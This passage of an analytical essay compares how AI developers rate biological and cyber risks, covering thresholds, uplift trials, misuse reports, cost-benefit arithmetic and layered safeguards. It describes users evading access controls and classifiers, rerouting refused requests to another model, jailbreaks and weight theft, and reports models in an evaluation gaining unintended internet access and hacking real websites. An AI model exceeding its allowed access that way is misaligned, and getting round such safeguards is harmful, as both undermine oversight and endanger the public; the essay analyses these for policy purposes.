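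Anthropic's own estimates help to explain why he worries about other routes. As Mowshowitz reports them, Anthropic puts the chance that a given threat actor makes an attempt at 1% to 10%, and the chance that an attempt succeeds in creating something much worse than COVID-19 at 1% to 10%. It then puts the chance that the weapon gets used, deliberately or by accident, at 5% to 20% per decade. Taking 5%, 5% and 10% as examples gives 1 in 4,000 for each actor. If a model raised the chance of success from 5% to 15%, the risk would triple to about 1 in 1,300, whether the model had replaced a specialist or just helped the existing team make fewer mistakes. (Mowshowitz considers several of Anthropic's figures too low, especially the chance of accidental release.)

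Anthropic's side has some merit too. Mowshowitz himself isn't very worried by a model that makes people 1.42 times as likely to succeed, the estimate from the trial with novices. He worries about extreme acceleration, perhaps tenfold or more, and above all about models that let people do what they otherwise couldn't. Testing whether a model can replace a scarce expert is a fairly good way to look for models of this last kind, but it could miss extreme acceleration.

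### Warning levels below the threshold

Whenever a threshold covers the whole path from design to deployment, it is easier to conclude that a model hasn't crossed it than that it has. A company needs evidence about every stage to show that a model has crossed the threshold, but can point to one stage where the model is weak or the evidence is missing to show that it hasn't. The company also can't ethically test all the stages together. Mythos 5 was strong on several tests, but its weak ideas and poor judgement were enough to keep it below CB-2.

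The essay on intermediate warning levels, first posted on the forum LessWrong, makes this argument and proposes a remedy. According to the summary in gentic.news' *Anthropic's CB-2 Gap Shows Biorisk Thresholds Need Intermediate Warning Levels*, companies would keep the existing thresholds as red lines but add lower levels based on measurable results, such as how much faster people finish a task with the model in an uplift trial, or how much human correction the model's work needs. Each company would commit in advance to which results trigger stronger protections, so that it couldn't play them down after seeing them.

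Currently, a company that thinks a model is close to a threshold can add protections, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5, but its policy doesn't require it to. Outsiders can't tell whether it would do the same for the next model. A warning level would make those protections mandatory.

The crop exercise shows what a trigger might look like and why it would be hard to set. If Anthropic had promised to act whenever a model cut expert planning time by 90%, the graders' estimate for Mythos 5 would easily have met that threshold. But such a rule requires measuring how long planning takes without AI, which means paying for more teams that don't use the model. It also needs a threshold that separates dangerous help from the ordinary usefulness of a good assistant. And a large speed-up in writing plans may mean only a small one in a laboratory, where cells still take days to grow.

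A company could also reword a warning level, as Anthropic reworded CB-2. But if the level were a number, such as a 90% cut in planning time, outsiders could at least spot a change easily.

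## What do real use and misuse show?

Tests can show what a model could do for an attacker, but not whether attackers are using it. Some of the best evidence of that comes from AI companies' records of how people use their models. In September 2026, Anthropic published what it believes is the first evidence from any private company of use that could support biological weapons development. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes five such cases, alongside others involving hacking, fraud and propaganda, all between December 2025 and August 2026.

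### Five cases at Anthropic

The users in the biology cases were working scientists who got around Anthropic's controls on where people can use Claude. Two cases involved gain-of-function research on dangerous viruses, which gives the viruses new or stronger properties.

| Subject of the research | What Claude did | What Anthropic reports about the effect |
|---|---|---|
| Making the chikungunya virus spread more easily and evade immunity | A classifier blocked work on a grant application; Claude later helped edit research documents | Editorial help only |
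| Adapting bird flu to mammals | Helped with planning, data analysis and writing for several weeks | Limited uplift, mostly clerical |
| How the virus family that includes smallpox evades immunity | Drafted a complete grant application in about an hour | No estimate |
| A catalogue of animal venoms, with the stated aim of finding new medicines | Helped build the catalogue and software for optimising the molecules | No estimate |
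| Redesigning toxins on a computer for a national research programme | Helped with several projects and co-wrote progress reports | No estimate |

Anthropic's filters stopped only part of the misuse, though headlines about the report tended to say the company had "blocked" it. The filters confined the bird flu researcher to the company's weakest models. They let most of the venom and toxin work through because Anthropic had designed them mainly to keep novices away from known weapons. The company banned accounts in all five cases, but in the chikungunya case, the operator of the platform that served the researchers was back within days.

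Anthropic concludes from the cases that states of concern are linked to significant dual-use research, and that the scientists involved routinely get around its access controls, often knowing their work could be misused. It doesn't take the cases as evidence of "the imminence of biological threats currently uplifted by Claude".

### Why intent is hard to judge

Research into how a virus evades the immune system can help someone weaken the virus for a vaccine or make it more dangerous. Both projects might begin with the same experiments and grant application, so an AI company that reads every message may still be unable to tell them apart.

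The scientists themselves may not know that their work serves a weapons programme. Anthropic gives the example of Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme, which employed thousands of researchers, most of whom believed they were doing basic or defensive science. Someone who openly tells a chatbot about plans to hurt people is easier to catch, but is probably not very sophisticated.

Gregory Koblentz, a biodefence scholar at George Mason University, gave the most substantial criticism of the report in an interview for Gounder's *Anthropic report* (2026). He argued that studying these pathogens isn't suspicious in itself, because they currently threaten public health in various parts of the world. A link to a military institute doesn't prove much either, since the US military also funds research on infectious diseases that threaten its troops. To judge whether a project belonged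 to a weapons programme, Koblentz would want to know about the researcher's earlier publications, the funding, and any other evidence that the country had such a programme.

Anthropic puts a lot of weight on these users hiding who or where they were. Koblentz agrees that secrecy can be a warning sign, but scientists might also hide these details to get the best available tools. Anyone in a blocked country has to evade the block to use Claude, whatever their research. When Anthropic reviewed 30 days of activity linked to "adversarial state institutions", it found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. Evasion therefore does little to distinguish dangerous researchers from harmless ones. One user's request that Claude keep a toxin's identity vague in progress reports is more suspicious, though it could also have an innocent explanation, such as protecting unpublished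 work.

Anthropic also had its own reasons to publish the report. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI*, notes that the company was planning to sell shares to the public and that one of its researchers had announced his resignation over safety two days earlier. A report about catching misuse makes a company look responsible, but Anthropic also made the unflattering admission that several of the projects got substantial help.

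### Did the model's help matter?

No case in the report shows a project that would have failed without Claude. The bird flu researcher used Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, which Anthropic says can't do expert-level biology. Claude Opus 5 is much stronger, and it clearly saved somebody time by writing the grant application in an hour. But a laboratory that already has the facilities and staff could have written the application itself.

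In the chikungunya case, the operator also set up the platform so that requests Claude would refuse went to a competitor's model instead. As Gounder points out, Anthropic didn't say which model that was or whether it answered. The researchers may have got more help than Anthropic could see.

We can also learn little about the thresholds from these cases, because the users were professionals, not the novices that CB-1 and High concern, and none of them had Fable or Mythos, the Anthropic models closest to CB-2. The cases do show that some trained scientists want this help enough to break the rules to get it.

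### Requests from the public, and cases in court

The best evidence about ordinary users comes from a *Wall Street Journal* investigation, which The Decoder summarises in *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes*. The Journal reported that hundreds of people had asked ChatGPT how to make poisons or biological weapons since the summer of 2025. Some got step-by-step answers that OpenAI employees thought a high school biology student could follow. OpenAI suspended the accounts but didn't report any of them to the authorities, and the law didn't require it to. OpenAI says in *Our commitment to community safety* that it notifies law enforcement when conversations point to an imminent and credible risk to others, so it presumably judged that these didn't.

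These answers are a serious failure of the safeguards. But the "hundreds" include people who were curious or testing the limits, and nobody has shown that any of them tried to carry out the instructions. Instructions that look easy to follow may also be wrong or fail in practice, as novices in the eight-week laboratory trial found with much more benign tasks.

No publicly known attack or prosecution seems to involve a model giving someone working help with a biological weapon. The nearest cases involve explosives. Small Wars Journal (2026) describes a charge sheet alleging that a member of a terrorist cell asked a commercial chatbot about bomb-making, as part of a plot that killed eleven people. The cell chose explosives even though it included radicalised medical professionals. Someone also allegedly used a chatbot to research explosives before the bombing of a California fertility clinic,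 the subject of The New York Times' *Man Charged With Providing Material Used in Fertility Clinic Bombing* (2025).

In a lawsuit that comes closer to biology, a Charlotte man claims that ChatGPT gave his estranged wife detailed instructions for poisoning him, according to KNST AM 790's *Man Sues OpenAI Alleging ChatGPT Helped Wife Form Plot To Poison Him* (2026). This is only an allegation, and many poisons are not biological.

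A chatbot can also appear in a case without having helped with the weapon. The Washington Times (2026) reported that an Ohio man sent officials nearly 50 letters containing white powder, which he sometimes described as the toxin ricin. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *New Albany man pleads guilty*, he asked ChatGPT about the charges and prison sentence he might face.

Real ricin cases happen without AI too. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Foreign national pleads guilty* describes a woman who made ricin at home in 2020, two years before ChatGPT was released, and mailed it to the White House and to police in Texas. If a future defendant has asked a chatbot about ricin, prosecutors will still have to work out whether the answers made any difference. And because ricin doesn't spread from person to person, even a clear case of AI helping someone make it would be little evidence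 about whether AI raises the risk of a pandemic.

### In cyber, the harm is already visible

In Anthropic's report, which covers both fields over the same months, the biology cases consist of research, much of it paperwork, while the hacking cases have victims. Criminals using Claude took more than a terabyte of data from a technology provider, including millions of payment card records, and got into airline systems that held tens of millions of passenger records. In another attack, they extracted login data covering more than 40 organisations in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all the work. A Russian espionage group used Claude to rebuild its malware whenever security software detected it.

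Government agencies report the same trend. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" in attacks by people using AI agents since September, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, more than seven times the daily rate in the spring, when it received fewer than 200 a month, according to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026). On 5 December, the FBI warned that AI-enabled campaigns had been targeting critical infrastructure around the world since at least October, according to Newsweek's *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks* (2026).

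Some of this evidence is imprecise. The Japanese figure counts breaches of every kind, and investigators think many of them involved AI, but nobody knows how many. Still, three governments noticed a rise during the same season, and Anthropic observed some of the attacks as they happened.

This harm fits OpenAI's definition of High better than its definition of Critical. The British agency said the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent, but not new in kind, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly all of them. Many of the attackers used cheap open models. The recorded attacks therefore support the claim that AI increases the volume of ordinary hacking, but Astra's Critical rating still depends on what it did in tests.

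Biology has no such record, even at the lower level. With its High rating for biology, OpenAI anticipates more frequent attacks by non-state groups, but nobody has reported an increase.

### How much a quiet record can tell us

Biological attacks by non-state groups were very rare before AI, and the best-known ones killed few people. In 1984, followers of the guru Rajneesh contaminated salad bars in Oregon and made 751 people ill, but nobody died. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money and trained scientists, but its biological attacks in the early 1990s caused no known deaths. It later killed more than a dozen people with a chemical weapon. In 2001, letters containing anthrax killed five people in the United States. The FBI concluded that the sender was a scientist at an Army biodefence laboratory, who died before he could stand trial.

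That is five deaths in about four decades, and no known non-state attack has come close to causing an epidemic. This suggests a low base rate for catastrophe, but the record is too short to show how low. If a disaster has a fixed yearly chance *p*, the chance of getting through *n* years without one is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Over 50 years, this chance falls to 5% when *p* is about 6%. Fifty years without a disaster would therefore rule out a yearly risk above about 6% with 95% confidence, but would still be consistent with a risk of 1% or 2%.

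For the four years since ChatGPT came out, the same calculation rules out only a yearly risk above 53%, which nobody was proposing.

The absence of a catastrophe in those four years is very weak evidence against even a fivefold increase in risk from AI. For the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, 46 experts and 22 generalist forecasters estimated the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. Longterm Wiki's *Bioweapons Risk* gives the experts' figures as 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if models reached certain capabilities. The chance of four years without such an epidemic is 98.8% at the lower figure and 94.1% at the higher one. Someone who started out thinking the two figures equally likely would, after four such years, still give the higher one a 49% chance.

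The record is better evidence about small attacks, because there are more of them. Suppose police normally uncover two homemade toxin plots a year (an invented number). If models had made such plots ten times as common, police would have uncovered about 80 in four years instead of eight, and someone would have noticed the increase. Investigators now look at suspects' chatbot conversations, so they would probably also have noticed that models were involved. The lack of such cases is decent evidence that chatbots have not already given large numbers of would-be attackers the ability to use biology as a weapon.

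Real use and misuse are weaker evidence about the newest models. GPT-6.2 Astra has been on sale for less than three weeks, and a biological project can take months or years. Investigators can also be slow to recognise an attack. In Oregon, they didn't establish that the outbreak was deliberate until the following year.

The people in this record also mostly used models with safeguards on, so a lack of attacks could mean that the models don't help much, that the safeguards work, or that hardly anyone has tried.

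### What national security experts think

With so few events to count, people often turn to expert opinion. *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 111 national security practitioners and experts by the Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank. In its best-known result, 70% of respondents think AI already meaningfully increases the risk of bioweapons development or will within two to three years.

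The 70% figure comes from an optional section that only 25 people answered, most of them specialists in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, though *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) presents it as the view of more than 100 experts. It represents about 17 people. About eight (33% of respondents) said that AI already increases the risk, and about nine (37%) expected it to within two to three years.

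Even if those 25 had been a random sample, which they weren't, the 95% interval would run from roughly 50% to 85%. The institute recruited people through professional networks and their recommendations, and 111 of the 350 it invited took part, all based in the United States. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues acknowledge that this may over-represent people who already take AI risk seriously. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on such risks, supported the survey.

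Biologists may be less convinced of the risk than security experts. In the Institute for Security and Technology's *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence*, one speaker was surprised to find more agreement about the risk in the survey than among people who build biological AI models or have laboratory experience. Security experts may overestimate the danger because they don't know how hard the work is, or biologists may underestimate it because they don't spend their time thinking about attackers.

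The respondents also disagreed among themselves. Most accepted that AI can already design pathogens, and 52% thought it would help attackers more than defenders, while 12% thought the opposite. But some considered design the easy part. One wrote that it was "not nearly as important" as being able to grow, store and spread a pathogen.

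## Do biology and cyber differ in ways that call for different ratings?

People who think companies should rate biology at least as high as cyber mostly point to how much damage an attack could do, while those who think it should be rated lower mostly point to how hard an attack is to carry out. Both can be right, because a disaster can be enormous and very unlikely.

### How much damage, and who can stop it

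Anthropic argues in its February risk report that even a modest AI-driven increase in the risk of an attack with a known pathogen should be a high priority, because robust defences are harder to build in biology than in cyber and because an attack may come without early warning.

To show the possible scale, it cites estimates that COVID-19 caused 7 to 13 million excess deaths and between $8.5 trillion of lost output over two years and $28 trillion over six. NotPetya, the Russian malware that spread worldwide in 2017 and is perhaps the costliest cyberattack so far, did about $10 billion of damage. In lost output alone, the pandemic therefore cost 850 to 2,800 times as much.

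However, COVID-19 wasn't a deliberate attack. Natural pandemics show what a pathogen can do once it spreads, but they don't show that an attacker could make a pathogen and get it to spread. The anthrax letters of 2001 were a deliberate attack, and they killed five people. Among deliberate attacks of the past few decades, cyberattacks have done far more economic damage than biological ones.

The argument about reversibility is stronger. A company can restore its files from a backup, and a bank can reverse some fraudulent payments, but nobody can recall a virus that passes from person to person. Some cyber damage is permanent too, since a hospital can't undo the theft of medical records, and patients can die when ransomware shuts it down. But most cyberattacks stop spreading once people disconnect or repair the affected machines, while an outbreak keeps growing until enough people are immune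 or change their behaviour.

AI also helps defenders more directly in cyber than in biology. A defender who uses a model to find a flaw can repair it, which protects everyone who installs the repair. For weapons, Anthropic saw "no clear reason to expect an offsetting improvement in defensive capabilities" in an earlier version of its policy. Learning that somebody could make a pathogen more dangerous doesn't make anyone immune to it. After scientists published the genome of the COVID-19 virus in January 2020, most people who wanted a vaccine waited more than a year for one.

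Cyber defence can still be slow. The WannaCry ransomware hit British hospitals in 2017, two months after Microsoft had released a patch for the flaw it exploited. In August 2026, more than 100 companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, warned of a "limited window to strengthen cyber defenses", according to beSpacific's *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026). They were particularly worried about hospitals and water treatment plants. Developers may be able to write a patch in a day, but an organisation with old equipment and few technical staff can take years to install it, or may never do so.

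A worst-case biological attack would do more harm than a worst-case cyberattack, and biological defences are slower. This supports strong precautions if models can help attackers, but it doesn't show whether they can.

### How much do the physical barriers help?

A hacker with a working exploit has already done most of the hard work, and can copy the exploit for free. Someone with a good plan for a biological weapon still has to obtain materials, do delicate work with living things, and avoid getting caught or infected.

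Anthropic accepts this kind of argument for radiological and nuclear weapons. It leaves them out of its risk report because the main bottleneck is access to materials, whereas knowledge can speed up the development of chemical and biological weapons much more. The answer therefore depends on whether biology is more like software, where knowledge is most of what an attacker needs, or more like nuclear weapons.

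Ho and Berg put more weight on the physical obstacles than Jia, Bostock and Mak do. The laboratory trial with novices partly supports both views, because very few people finished, but many were held back by bad advice that a better model might not give.

Design itself has become easier for experts. According to Bettelheim and Owens, a Stanford team reported in August 2026 that it had designed a synthetic virus using a different kind of generative AI from chatbots. They describe this as the first time anyone had used the technology to create an organism not seen in nature. The team consisted of scientists with a well-equipped laboratory, so its success is much better evidence about the threat from experts than from novices.

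Slow feedback is another barrier. A hacker can attack a copy of the target thousands of times, see what fails and try again within seconds. A biologist may wait days or weeks to find out whether one step worked, and an attacker can't rehearse the spread of a disease without starting an outbreak. An attacker's plan is therefore likely to contain unnoticed mistakes. But slow feedback also makes good advice more valuable, because avoiding a single mistake can save weeks.

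Slow feedback limits researchers as well. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) compares a year of real attacks with a standard catalogue of hacking techniques. Biosecurity researchers have no such collection of attacks to study.

Finally, few people attempt biological attacks. Anthropic's criteria give lower priority to kinds of attack that have been rare or less damaging in the past, unless there are specific reasons to expect AI to change the pattern. Biological attacks have been rare and have caused limited casualties, so biology is on Anthropic's list under that exception. AI could remove the shortages of knowledge and skill that have held attackers back.

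The rarity of people who want to commit mass murder is also less reassuring when a product has very many users. If one person in ten million wanted to kill as many people as possible, a service with 100 million users would have about ten such users. Most would presumably never try, and most who tried would fail, but a developer can't assume that none would succeed.

These barriers justify a lower estimate of how likely an attack is to succeed. They are a weaker reason to lower the capability rating, because OpenAI's High level for biology only requires that a model meaningfully help novices, which it could do even if nearly all of them still failed.

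### Why Anthropic leaves cyber out

Anthropic has never had a formal threshold for cyber, but its policy used to give cyber more attention. The commentary *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* quotes the 2024 version's statement that cyber operations "require significant investigation". Williams and Freund point out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that Anthropic removed the references to cyber operations in February 2026 without explaining why. They guess that the company now considers such risks unlikely to cause catastrophic harm.

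Mowshowitz similarly takes the reason to be that cyber is "insufficiently catastrophic on its own". That reading fits the criteria in the February report. Hacking is common and AI plainly makes it easier, so cyber is a strong candidate on likelihood and the role of AI. It is weaker on the size of the harm and on a further criterion, which gives priority to threats with few early warning signs.

Anthropic's view of chemical weapons helps explain why it left cyber out. It expects that attackers would have to scale up many smaller attacks to cause a catastrophe, which would give people a chance to notice and respond first. The same is true of most hacking, but not of the scenario behind OpenAI's Critical level for cyber, in which a single actor causes a catastrophe by attacking military or industrial systems. If that scenario is realistic, Anthropic's reason for leaving cyber out looks much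 weaker.

Mowshowitz calls the omission "odd, even now", and argues that in practice a company has to deal with cyber anyway. Anthropic's restriction of Mythos Preview, one of its most important safety decisions, supports his argument. The company restricted the model because of its hacking ability, but states in a footnote to the system card that the decision did not stem from its Responsible Scaling Policy, its main policy for catastrophic risk.

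Cyber also affects the risks that Anthropic does include. In one evaluation, according to Mowshowitz, its models had unintended internet access 141,006 times and hacked real websites in three incidents. The company found out only when events at OpenAI prompted it to review old records. Anthropic has since raised its estimate of misalignment risk from very low to low, citing greater uncertainty after incidents in cyber evaluations.

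Anthropic discusses biology and cyber together when it addresses governments. Its policy framework, published in June, calls for investment in society's resilience to make both biological and cyber attacks harder to carry out (Anthropic, 2026). For legal compliance, the company also uses a definition of catastrophic risk that includes a single incident causing more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Hackers could do that much damage without threatening civilisation.

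A company can reasonably decide that hacking is less likely than a pandemic to destabilise the world. But without a cyber threshold, Anthropic hasn't said what would make it restrict the next model's hacking skills, or committed to restricting them. It acted cautiously with Mythos Preview, and outsiders have to trust that it will do so again.

### A worked example

Anthropic defines expected damages as the probability of each possible harm multiplied by its size, added up over all the harms. For harm that AI adds, a simple version is:

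added harm per year = attempts per year × increase in the chance of success × harm per success

All the numbers in this table are invented. The harm in biology is measured in money so that the rows are comparable, although money is a poor measure of deaths.

| | Attempts per year | Increase in the chance of success | Harm per success | Added harm per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber | 100,000 | 3 in 100 | $2 million | $6 billion |
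| Biology, small increase | 2 | 1 in 10,000 | $10 trillion | $2 billion |
| Biology, larger increase | 2 | 1 in 1,000 | $10 trillion | $20 billion |

The two biology rows differ only in how much the model increases an attacker's chance of success. The added harm from cyber is three times that from biology with the small increase, but less than a third of it with the larger one. The two harms are equal when the increase is 3 in 10,000.

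Changing the number of attempts or the harm per success tenfold would have the same effect. But the harm from a pandemic is known to within a factor of a few, and past attempts put some limit on estimates of how many people will try. Nobody knows to within a factor of ten how much a model changes a real attacker's chances, so the result depends mostly on that input.

A trial can't measure it directly either. To be 95% confident that the chance of success with a model is below 3 in 10,000, researchers would need about 10,000 people to try and all of them to fail. The laboratory trial with novices had only 153 people, so researchers use easier tasks and then guess how the results apply to a real attack.

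The example also shows why everyday experience is a bad guide to which risk is greater. Even with the larger increase, AI would add only one biological disaster every 500 years on average. In almost any year, someone comparing the two fields would see $6 billion of extra damage from hacking and none from biology, and would conclude that cyber was the bigger problem.

Cyber has rare disasters too, and an average of $2 million per attack leaves them out. Suppose that one group a year tries to cripple a country's essential systems, that a model raises its chance of success by one percentage point, and that success would cost $1 trillion. That adds $10 billion a year in expected damage, more than all the ordinary hacking in the table. These numbers are as invented as the others and as hard to check. OpenAI has shown that Astra can break into hardened software, but no test shows how often a break-in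 would turn into a disaster. The evidence for the Critical rating in cyber is much stronger than any in biology on what a model can do, but little stronger on how much harm will follow.

### Should the two share a scale?

Much of the argument depends on expecting a High rating to mean the same thing in biology as in cyber. Attackers in the two fields have different aims. Most criminal hackers want money, so they need victims who can pay, and spies want to stay unnoticed. Someone who releases a contagious disease can't collect a ransom and can't easily protect their own side. Threats of arrest or retaliation may therefore deter many hackers but have little effect on the few people who want mass death.

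A shared label can also hide differences within a field. OpenAI gives biology and chemistry a single rating, yet Anthropic considers chemical weapons less likely than biological weapons to enable harm on a comparable scale. Within biology, Anthropic prioritizes threats with pandemic potential. A toxin that harms only the people exposed to it is a much smaller danger than a virus that spreads, but a model that helped novices make either could be rated High.

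The case for a common scale is that companies and governments have limited time and money, and comparable ratings help them decide which risks to work on first. A common scale also makes it harder for a company to apply a laxer standard in one field than in the other without anyone noticing.

Companies could keep separate capability levels, publish an estimate of added harm next to each one, and state the three inputs to that estimate. Readers could then see whether a company was worried because attacks are frequent, because the model helps a lot or because a successful attack would be terrible. Anthropic already roughly estimates expected damages in some cases when choosing which threats to prioritise. The published estimates would be very uncertain, so a range would be better than a single number, which could mislead people by looking precise.

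### How much proof should a rating require?

Companies often have to rate a model before they know whether it has crossed the threshold for a risk level. They can either assign the level only when the evidence shows that the model has crossed the threshold, or assign it unless the evidence shows that the model hasn't.

Claude Opus 4 shows how much can depend on this choice. In Anthropic's trial of planning for biological weapons, participants using the model scored 63%, compared with 25% for those with only the internet. That is 2.53 times as high, below the 2.8 that Anthropic had set as its indicator for stronger protections, and every participant's plan had critical failures. If Anthropic had required proof before adding those protections, the trial would have been a reason to wait.

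But the 63% had a margin of 13 points either way. At 76%, the top of that range, the ratio would be about 3.0, so the trial couldn't rule out that the model was above the line. Participants with the weaker Claude Sonnet 4 scored 42%, with a margin of 11 points, and the top of that range gives a ratio of only 2.1. Anthropic applied stronger protections to Opus 4 but not to Sonnet 4. This fits the precautionary rule, although Anthropic also relied on other tests.

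Anthropic had adopted a version of this rule in October 2024. According to the changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026), the company began to require an affirmative case that a model was "sufficiently far" from each threshold, because tests fixed in advance might miss new risks. It also dropped a fixed sixfold safety buffer because the science of evaluation wasn't mature enough to determine how large the buffer should be.

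Anthropic replaced those rules in February 2026 with a policy that requires it to address whether a model has crossed a threshold. For a model close to a threshold, this standard is easier to meet than the old one. Under the old rule, Anthropic would have struggled to argue that Mythos 5 was sufficiently far from the CB-2 threshold.

The two rules give different results for today's leading models:

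| Level | Rating if the evidence must show a crossing | Rating if the company must rule out a crossing |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber, OpenAI's Critical | Critical | Critical |
| Biology, OpenAI's High | Probably High | High |
| Biology, OpenAI's Critical | Not Critical | Arguably Critical |
| Biology, Anthropic's CB-2 | Not CB-2 | Arguably CB-2 |

Cyber gets the same rating under either standard of proof because Astra carried out the attacks itself. Biology is only "probably" High under the stricter standard because novices' gains on written tasks haven't clearly carried over to the laboratory. OpenAI's evidence against a Critical rating in biology is weak enough that a sceptical reviewer could conclude it doesn't rule that rating out.

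The gap between OpenAI's ratings for the two fields therefore depends partly on the burden of proof. If the company had to convincingly rule out a Critical rating in both fields, the gap might disappear even if the models' capabilities stayed the same.

A rule that requires proof of danger has a serious flaw, because a company can keep its ratings low by not testing, and an untested model then gets a better rating than a carefully tested one. This is a real problem in biology. Bettelheim and Owens report that researchers at six universities, including Johns Hopkins and Oxford, have warned that developers often release specialised biological models without basic safety assessments.

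The precautionary rule has the opposite problem. Nobody can prove that a capable model won't help an expert do something new, so every strong model would eventually get the top rating, and the rating would no longer distinguish between them. Anthropic describes a milder form of this problem in biology, a "zone of ambiguity" where its tests can't show convincingly that the risk is low or that it is high. It added safeguards as a precaution, but found that its uncertainty gave it a weak case for persuading other companies and governments to act.

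Either rule gives a company reasons to skew its judgement. Under Anthropic's earlier policy, crossing a higher threshold would have required very costly safeguards or even a pause. Williams and Freund relay the company's argument that this gave it an incentive not to declare a threshold crossed. Outside review would do more than a rule change to address this. Tom Inglesby, who directs the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, told Bettelheim and Owens that the public needs to know that the most powerful models are "being reviewed for high-end national security risks". Such review would cover both biology and cyber, and he takes no position on which deserves the higher rating.

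How long proof takes should also matter. OpenAI settled Astra's cyber rating within a month, so it could hold the model back while it decided, but it took more than a year to reach a firm High rating in biology. A company that waited for proof before adding safeguards might sell several generations of models without them in that time.

The right amount of caution also depends on what the caution costs. Suppose that safeguards cost *C*, that an unprotected model over the threshold would add expected harm *L*, and that the safeguards would prevent all of it. If *p* is the chance that the model is over the threshold, safeguards are worth having when *p* × *L* is greater than *C*, or:

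*p* > *C* / *L*

If acting costs $200 million a year (an invented figure) and the table's small increase in biology adds $2 billion of harm, a company should act once it thinks there is a 10% chance that the model has crossed the threshold. If the added harm is $20 billion, as with the larger increase, it should act at 1%. In both cases, the company should act before it has proof.

The calculation favours precaution less when the response is as drastic as the halt in development that OpenAI's Critical level requires. If a halt cost $10 billion, the company would need to be more than 50% confident to justify it with the higher harm figure, and couldn't justify it at all with the lower one. A model at Critical would presumably cause more harm than the table assumes, which would lower the required confidence. But a company could reasonably use the precautionary rule for High and demand more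 evidence for Critical, especially if it can strengthen safeguards without changing the rating.

Anthropic's current policy already varies the burden of proof in a similar way. Its two weapons thresholds refer to what AI systems can do, while its threshold for misaligned AI applies as soon as it is "plausible" that a system could carry out sabotage with disastrous consequences. That threshold's first requirement is only that the company report on the system's capabilities, its monitoring and the overall risk. A comparable early threshold for novel biological weapons, or for cyber, could take effect long before anyone had proof and add very little burden.

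## What safeguards does a high biology rating bring, and do they hold?

A developer can still sell a model with a high biology rating, but with protections meant to keep the most dangerous help from the wrong people. Each protection sometimes fails, so companies use several at once. In a hypothetical case, a model's training fails to stop one dangerous request in ten, and a separate filter also misses one in ten. If the two fail independently, together they let through one in a hundred. But a single mistake can disable several layers at once, as Anthropic discovered in 2026.

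### From refusals to locked weights

Developers start by training the model to refuse dangerous requests. The model itself does the refusing, so this safeguard still works if a separate filter fails or is turned off. However, some users will try to get around the refusals, which is called jailbreaking.

Classifiers check requests and answers from outside the model. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the company builds them by writing rules about what to allow and block, developing training data based on those rules, and training a smaller AI system on the data. The company also sets the classifier to block some content that is very likely harmless. This safety margin lets fewer dangerous requests through but also blocks more harmless ones.

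Rerouting makes those false alarms less annoying. When one of Fable 5's newer classifiers fires in Anthropic's apps, the latest Claude Opus model answers instead, and the user sees which model it was. For developers who build on Claude, the request is blocked with a reason unless they choose to have another model answer. More than 95% of sessions never trigger this, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. That figure is a poor guide to how often biologists do, since most people use Claude for something else.

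A rerouted user can still get a lot of help. Claude Opus 5, which took over as the fallback model, is itself at CB-1 and drafted a grant application on poxviruses in about an hour. On all its recent frontier models, Anthropic also has a narrower set of classifiers that block requests about known weapons outright.

Account monitoring is meant to catch misuse that the instant checks missed. By May 2025, Anthropic was running more powerful classifiers after the fact to spot possible jailbreaks. It also pays people who report serious jailbreaks and hires firms to watch public forums and black markets for signs of others. OpenAI's monitoring of high-risk users for cyber abuse covers multiple conversations, which helps when someone splits a project into many innocent-looking requests.

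All of these layers except the refusals depend on the company running the model on its own systems. Anyone with a copy of the model's weights, the numbers that training produces, can run it without classifiers or monitoring. Anthropic conceded that if a sophisticated, well-resourced state made a determined attempt, it "could have a significant chance" of accessing Mythos 5's biological capabilities without safeguards, for instance by stealing the weights. It didn't think that such states were making this a priority, or that the risk was higher than for other models on the market. But CB-2 is about well-resourced teams, which states can assemble more easily than anyone else, so the safeguards are weakest against some of the actors that matter most for novel weapons.

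### One model, sold twice

Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 have identical weights, so any difference in what they will do for a biologist comes from their safeguards. Anthropic released both in June 2026. Fable 5 was released for general use, while Mythos 5 went to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers, in collaboration with the US government, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026).

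Anthropic treated the model as CB-1, so it applied its protections for known weapons: real-time classifiers, controls on who can be exempted from them, rewards for reporting jailbreaks, plans for responding quickly to new jailbreaks, and security for the model's weights. It then added a second set of classifiers to restrict frontier biology research, although it had judged that the model fell short of CB-2.

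This was much of what Anthropic had planned to do for a model that crossed the threshold. Whether Mythos 5 was just under or just over CB-2 therefore affected Fable's users less than it affected Anthropic's obligations, because the company could drop a voluntary precaution more easily than a required one.

The new classifiers initially blocked almost all biology, including much that Anthropic knew was harmless. Training them to tell the difference would have delayed the model's release by weeks or months for everyone. The breadth of the original block was therefore partly due to the release schedule, and isn't a good measure of how dangerous Anthropic thought ordinary biology questions were. Anthropic loosened the block in August.

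Anthropic kept the same biological safeguards for Fable 5.1 in September. By then, its Life Sciences Verification Program also let vetted people and organisations use Mythos 5.1 with looser restrictions on biology. A separate programme was due to do the same for cyber. Mythos 5.1 therefore still has safeguards for these users, and a drug company with access to its biology capabilities doesn't automatically get its hacking capabilities.

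### Vetting the users

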